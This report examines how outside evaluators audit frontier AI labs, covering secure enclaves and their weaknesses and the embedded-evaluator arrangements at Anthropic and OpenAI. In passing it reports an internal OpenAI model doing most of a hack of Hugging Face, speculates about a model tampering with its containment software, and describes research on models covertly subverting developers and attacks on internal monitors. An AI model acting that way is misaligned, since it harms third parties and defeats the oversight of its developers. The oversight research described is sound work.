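A partial solution is to approve a set of operations in advance. Pour Demain's design lets evaluators copy activations, change them, track which experts process each token and calculate gradients, while separate controls limit what leaves the enclave. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a similar standard interface, with an output filter that limits how much anyone can extract. A researcher could then train a probe inside the enclave to detect whether the model recognises tests, and export only the probe's accuracy.

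This would make some white-box research possible on closed models that outsiders can't study at all today. But a researcher who finds something unexpected may need an operation that isn't on the list, or may want to read the passages that set off the probe. Each such request reveals to the lab what the researcher suspects, and the lab can refuse it. METR had much the same problem when it asked companies for information for its Frontier Risk Report.

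### Hardware flaws and missing evidence

Enclaves can fail. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks on several kinds of chip, including one that infers secrets from patterns in the encrypted memory and another that gives the processor false information about where data is stored. An evaluator can reject a chip whose firmware is out of date, because the attestation report shows the version. Physical attacks are harder to rule out. *AViD Workshop 2026* warns that current enclaves give only limited protection against a skilled attacker with physical access to the hardware, and a lab that runs the enclave in its own data centre always has that access.

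Mistakes in the surrounding software can be just as serious. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems in an enclave system that WhatsApp built for AI features, eight of them severe. In one case, the system loaded configuration files after calculating the hash. A malicious insider at Meta, which owns WhatsApp, could have used those files to run harmful code while the attestation still looked correct.

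The same weakness casts doubt on Trask and colleagues' speculation in *Double Blind Evals* that if a model tampered with the software meant to contain it, the hash would no longer match and the enclave would stop at once. They describe the system as calculating the hashes while the software loads, so a later change might not show up.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on chips from different manufacturers. Suppose there are three, each with an independent 2% chance of a fatal flaw. The chance that all three give a false result is 0.0008%, but the chance that at least one of them leaks the secrets is almost 6%. Repetition therefore helps people who need to believe the result, but it increases the risk of exposure for those whose secrets are in the enclaves.

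#### The right model and all the data

Even a perfect enclave proves only what happened inside it. An attestation can include a hash of the weights, but it can't show that the lab sells a model with those weights. A lab could load a version that behaves better than its public model, and every signature would be valid. McCann-Sayles and Verma write that auditors using an enclave know they are testing the correct weights, but this is true only if the auditors already have the correct hash from a source they trust.

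The public log would solve this problem if labs also served their customers from enclaves. Inference verification might also solve it if outsiders could use that method. Until then, an evaluator could send the same harmless prompts to the enclave and to the public API and compare the answers. This would expose a crude substitution but probably not a careful one.

Training data poses a harder problem, and none of the four trials attempted it. Suppose an evaluator wants to search for leaked test questions, and the lab loads only 14 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens it trained on. The enclave can prove that the search covered those 14 trillion tokens and found nothing, but it can't reveal that a trillion are missing. To detect the omission, someone would have to verify the training run itself and link the finished weights to everything that went into them. *AViD Workshop 2026* lists this as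 a subject for future research and mentions two groups working on proofs of how much compute a lab used in training. A lab that wanted to offer such evidence would probably have to start recording it before training began.

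## Evaluators working inside the labs

An evaluator who uses a secure enclave can examine only what the lab loads into it. An embedded evaluator, who works at the lab with some of an employee's access, can ask an engineer which records exist, read them and investigate anything strange. Anthropic and OpenAI both brought in embedded evaluators in autumn 2026, on terms that give the labs considerable influence over what the public can read.

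### The September 2026 pledges

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down. He proposed that each frontier company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and assess training as well as finished models. Amodei called this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, compared it to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and committed Anthropic to it unilaterally. Gyges (2026) quotes the passage in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and answers the title question "No".

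OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same on the same day, according to Mowshowitz. Elon Musk, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella also called for embedded evaluators.

Companies made a weaker promise in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic, which signed it, describes it as a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that promise without letting an auditor into the building. When OpenAI announced its programme in November, it presented it as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that OpenAI is backing away from the stronger commitment, and hopes to be wrong.

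Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes the pledges but warns that they "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore the findings when making decisions.

### Five minimum conditions

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter, came out six days after Amodei's essay. More than 100 people signed it in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories work for METR and for Transluce, a nonprofit that OpenAI later chose as an evaluator, so the letter is partly one side's position in a negotiation. It sets five conditions:

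1. Evaluators are independent. They have full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. The lab does not own them or do other significant business with them, and no payment depends on what they find.
2. The lab embeds several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree with each other or with its employees.
3. Evaluators are open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak directly to the lab's board and can publish their evidence. The lab may redact only to protect critical interests, such as intellectual property, privacy and security, and has a limited time to do it.
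4. The lab does not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering results, and their funding is secure enough to survive such results.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the lab's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties. They can also talk to employees one to one.

The third condition is the most open to dispute, because a lab can describe almost any detail of its training as intellectual property. The signatories also wanted labs to embed evaluators in addition to publishing more and giving independent researchers more access.

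### METR at Anthropic

METR had started work at Anthropic a month before Amodei's essay. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff there from 12 August to 29 October. In mid-October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six METR employees working in Anthropic's offices with company equipment.

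The study examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If each model helps build the next one, dangerous abilities could arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them. Outsiders can't measure this speedup well, because the models that help a lab most are often unreleased.

METR interviewed Anthropic's staff about 15 times. It also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning, figures on compute and headcount, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this was more than METR had expected, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

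Midway through the study, Anthropic also dropped the part in which METR had planned to check how the company divided its compute between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion. Anthropic has since begun to report this division itself, but outsiders have to rely on the company's own account.

#### How much faster

METR published its results on 5 November. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The judgment applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. Much of the public evidence came from Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index.

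| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main analysis of the capabilities index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same analysis with other reasonable choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. METR suggested that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

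The scores for unreleased models make it hard to argue that Anthropic made one jump, with its Mythos model, and otherwise progressed at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could have argued this. The internal scores also raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. Independent researchers can now use this evidence too, which they would not have had if METR had stayed outside the labs.

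METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the contributions simply add up and Anthropic was progressing at twice its old rate, AI added 0.8 times the old rate, and Anthropic would have reached 1.2 times the old rate without it. If Anthropic was progressing at 1.3 times its old rate, AI added only 0.24 times the old rate. At 3 times, AI added 1.6 times the old rate.

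Anthropic's employees had a more dramatic impression. In informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system, they said on average that its best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but it doesn't contradict the estimate of two. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would take

0.45 + 0.55 / 12 = 0.50

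of the time it took before. A researcher who can write an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait days for chips to run it. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers described "signs of life".

#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact anything in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that was not already public. METR had the right to say when this happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and the report opens with such a statement. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

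METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table compares the withheld items, as Bot Mutiny summarises them, with what METR published on the same subject.

| Subject | What METR could publish | What METR saw but could not describe |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | The trend in benchmark scores, including those of unreleased models | Key intermediate measures |
| Causes | Its guess about AI's share, and its conclusion that faster growth in compute was not the cause | Estimates of algorithmic progress |
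| What happens next | That it had found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration | Details of bottlenecks and forecasts |

The last row matters most for anyone planning ahead, because whether Anthropic keeps accelerating depends on what limits its research. Readers have METR's conclusion on this but not the analysis behind it. The estimates of algorithmic progress would also have helped outsiders a great deal, since they need them to tell how much progress comes from better methods rather than more compute.

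It is hard to say how much the hidden evidence changed METR's mind. METR's overall range, 1.3 to 3, is barely narrower than the 1.1 to 2.9 that the published benchmark analysis allows. Perhaps the hidden evidence mainly convinced METR that the acceleration was real and caused by AI, and did little to narrow its estimate of the size. METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to interpret it.

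Anthropic described the redactions as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, who oversees Anthropic's scaling policy, defended the redactions as protecting commercially sensitive details. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but acknowledged that the redactions made those conclusions harder to check.

This reason has some force. A rival that learned how Anthropic had overcome a bottleneck could do the same, and it would be perverse for a safety study to speed up the race that Amodei wanted to slow. But the argument is stronger for some items than others. A rival might save months of work by reading a detailed account of a bottleneck, while it would learn little from a single estimate of algorithmic progress beyond the fact that faster progress was possible.

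Some secrets also stop being sensitive quickly. On 4 December, a month after METR's report, Anthropic published the pre-training losses of its models, including an unreleased one. METR had seen measurements from pre-training, but outsiders can't tell whether those losses were among the evidence that Anthropic removed. If they were, information that had been too sensitive to publish became public within a month.

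#### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also compared Anthropic's public and private statements about how much AI had sped up its research. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was considerable, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

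The public wording, "less than two", accurately described the central estimate. But it would also have fit a factor of 1.2, and it left out Anthropic's own view that the true figure might be above two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference matters because Anthropic has set an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. After reading the later study, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

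Nobody outside Anthropic could have noticed the gap between the two versions without seeing the private one. Anthropic could have redacted its private estimates from METR's account but evidently chose not to, which counts in its favour. This is the clearest case so far of an evaluator with inside access correcting the impression left by a lab's public document.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI says these evaluators will get some of the internal resources its own researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. The table draws on OpenAI's descriptions, as Mowshowitz quotes them, and on the evaluators' announcements.

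| Evaluator | What it will assess | Access | Length and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would catch them | At first, selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, test results and monitoring records | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Checkpoints from the run, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and monitoring records | A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, has preliminary agreement |
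| Goodfire | What a model's internals reveal about problems during training | Model internals, which it analyses with its own platform | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will also publish findings |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating for reward | A handful of models with raw reasoning traces, selected internal tests, and transcripts | Six weeks from early December; one public report |

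METR's assignment comes closest to the training records that outsiders have never seen. Within the run that OpenAI selected, METR sets its own priorities and can repeat its searches and experiments as it learns more. It also has some experience with OpenAI's monitors. In an October exercise listed on METR's *Updates* page, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found several new weaknesses. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

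Apollo Research will test four claims:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

The third claim depends on the fourth, because a year of clean records shows very little if OpenAI's monitors can't recognise a model's plans. Apollo will therefore need good evidence that the monitors can recognise such plans before it can reassure anyone about what happened inside the company.

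#### Apollo Research's terms

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats "meta-transparency", the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of Apollo's work, as essential. Apollo's other published terms concern redaction and conversations with employees.

Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. These terms contradict some press reports that OpenAI may suppress unfavourable findings. OpenAI could still weaken a finding by having confidential evidence for it removed. Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them, but readers would have to rely on it to do so.

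The rule on conversations with employees is stricter. Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo could look for logs that prove it or ask OpenAI for an attestation. If there were no logs and OpenAI declined to attest, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

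There is a decent case for this rule. Employees misremember things, and a formal statement, unlike a remark over lunch, puts the company on record. But a finding that no document supports may be one that only an insider could provide. Employees may also be reluctant to talk after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October.

#### Limits on access and publication

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information.

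Transluce also can't publish any results, good or bad, about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. The public knows least about these models, and one of them did most of the hacking of Hugging Face in July. If Transluce found the same tendencies in another internal model, it could not publish that finding.

However, the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that oversees OpenAI, will receive Transluce's full findings without redactions. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee. Someone other than the company's managers will therefore see the evidence, but the committee's members are not outside researchers and do not have to publish anything.

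Transluce writes that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Mowshowitz concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge but calls it good news, because nobody forced OpenAI to do it and the evaluators are credible. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale, a safety research group, warned that the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

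An inconclusive result would be worth publishing if Apollo could say exactly which missing evidence prevented a conclusion. But OpenAI, or a careless reader, might mistake "Apollo found no subversion" for "Apollo established that there was none".

### How the arrangements meet the five conditions

The table compares both labs' arrangements with the conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum letter.

| Condition | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's programme |
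|---|---|---|
| Independence | METR took no payment and controlled its methods and conclusions | Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control; Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| Several viewpoints | METR reported that its team was not unanimous; Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture | Four organisations with different methods |
| Openness | METR could describe the redactions, but Anthropic could remove anything non-public | Apollo and Transluce can describe the limits on their work; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
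| No retaliation | METR notes that criticising redactions could affect its future access | Transluce can appeal to a board committee, but OpenAI decides on further access |
| Employee-level access | Anthropic calls it "employee-like", but could refuse requests | Transluce says its access is not comparable; Apollo works under "scoped rules of access" |

Anthropic comes closer than OpenAI to the letter's proposal on access, while OpenAI has brought in a wider range of evaluators at once. Both fall short of it on openness. The letter would let a lab withhold information to protect critical interests, but Anthropic could remove any non-public fact, even a harmless one. Apollo's terms are slightly better in one respect, since they expressly forbid redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable.

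Neither lab protects its evaluators much against retaliation. A lab can punish an evaluator it dislikes without suing, by offering less access next time. METR has published criticism of Anthropic's evidence, wording and redactions, so the access Anthropic gives it in future will be a fair test of whether the lab retaliates against critics.

### A verdict without the evidence

Critics of the Anthropic study object that the public received its conclusion without the evidence for it. METR partly agrees, writing that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but would accept them if that was the only way to get the report. He also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

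The usual reply is that evaluators can say what the lab removed, and this is useful. In its Frontier Risk Report in May, METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In November it stated that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence. Without those statements, readers would have had no reason to trust one report more than the other. With a list of missing items, legislators also know what to ask for, and heavy redaction becomes embarrassing for the lab.

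But such a list can't replace the evidence, and METR found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what they hid. The problem is worst when the evidence is ambiguous. If nine in ten experts would draw the same conclusion from a set of records, a single team will probably draw it too, and the public loses little by trusting that team. If experts would split six to four, there is a 40% chance that the team holds the minority view, and readers may never learn that experts could disagree. METR described the redacted evidence as having several plausible interpretations, which is closer to the second case.

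Anthropic could reduce this problem without publishing secrets. It could show the same evidence to a second team with different assumptions and let that team say publicly whether it agreed with METR. Readers would then have a much better idea of how much the conclusion depends on who read the records. The letter's second condition suggests a similar approach.

Mowshowitz reports that the study led many people to expect faster progress in AI. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Independent researchers who want to know why METR's figure is so much higher can reanalyse the benchmark scores, but they can't examine the evidence that METR considered more informative.

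### Who chooses and pays the evaluators

The labs choose their evaluators. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce employees who work in its offices, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is reasonable for people who will see a lab's most valuable secrets, but it also lets the lab keep out someone it expects to be difficult.

Money gives the labs less influence, at least over the nonprofits. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations. METR received commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could easily survive without a lab's money. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, which pays for computing and provides equipment and a workspace.

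Goodfire's position is less clear. Its main audience is OpenAI's own staff, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. The Information, cited by Mowshowitz, reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but it is unusual for a lab to be assessed by a company it has considered buying.

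Jobs and friendships can also compromise an evaluator. One member of METR's Anthropic team had discussed a role at the company and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and assigned a colleague who had no such conflict to review the person's work. Before the study came out, Gyges quoted METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR, and that it also has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

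METR's record weakens the charge that it is too close to Anthropic to criticise it. In its review of the company's February 2026 Risk Report, METR wrote that it would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative answer. Its review of the August report again criticised Anthropic on an important point.

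Gyges' objection about authority is harder to answer. A bank can't choose its supervisor, refuse to hand over records, or send the supervisor away after a critical report, because the supervisor's powers come from the law. METR had no such powers when Anthropic dropped the check on its compute, so it could only tell the public that the check had not taken place.
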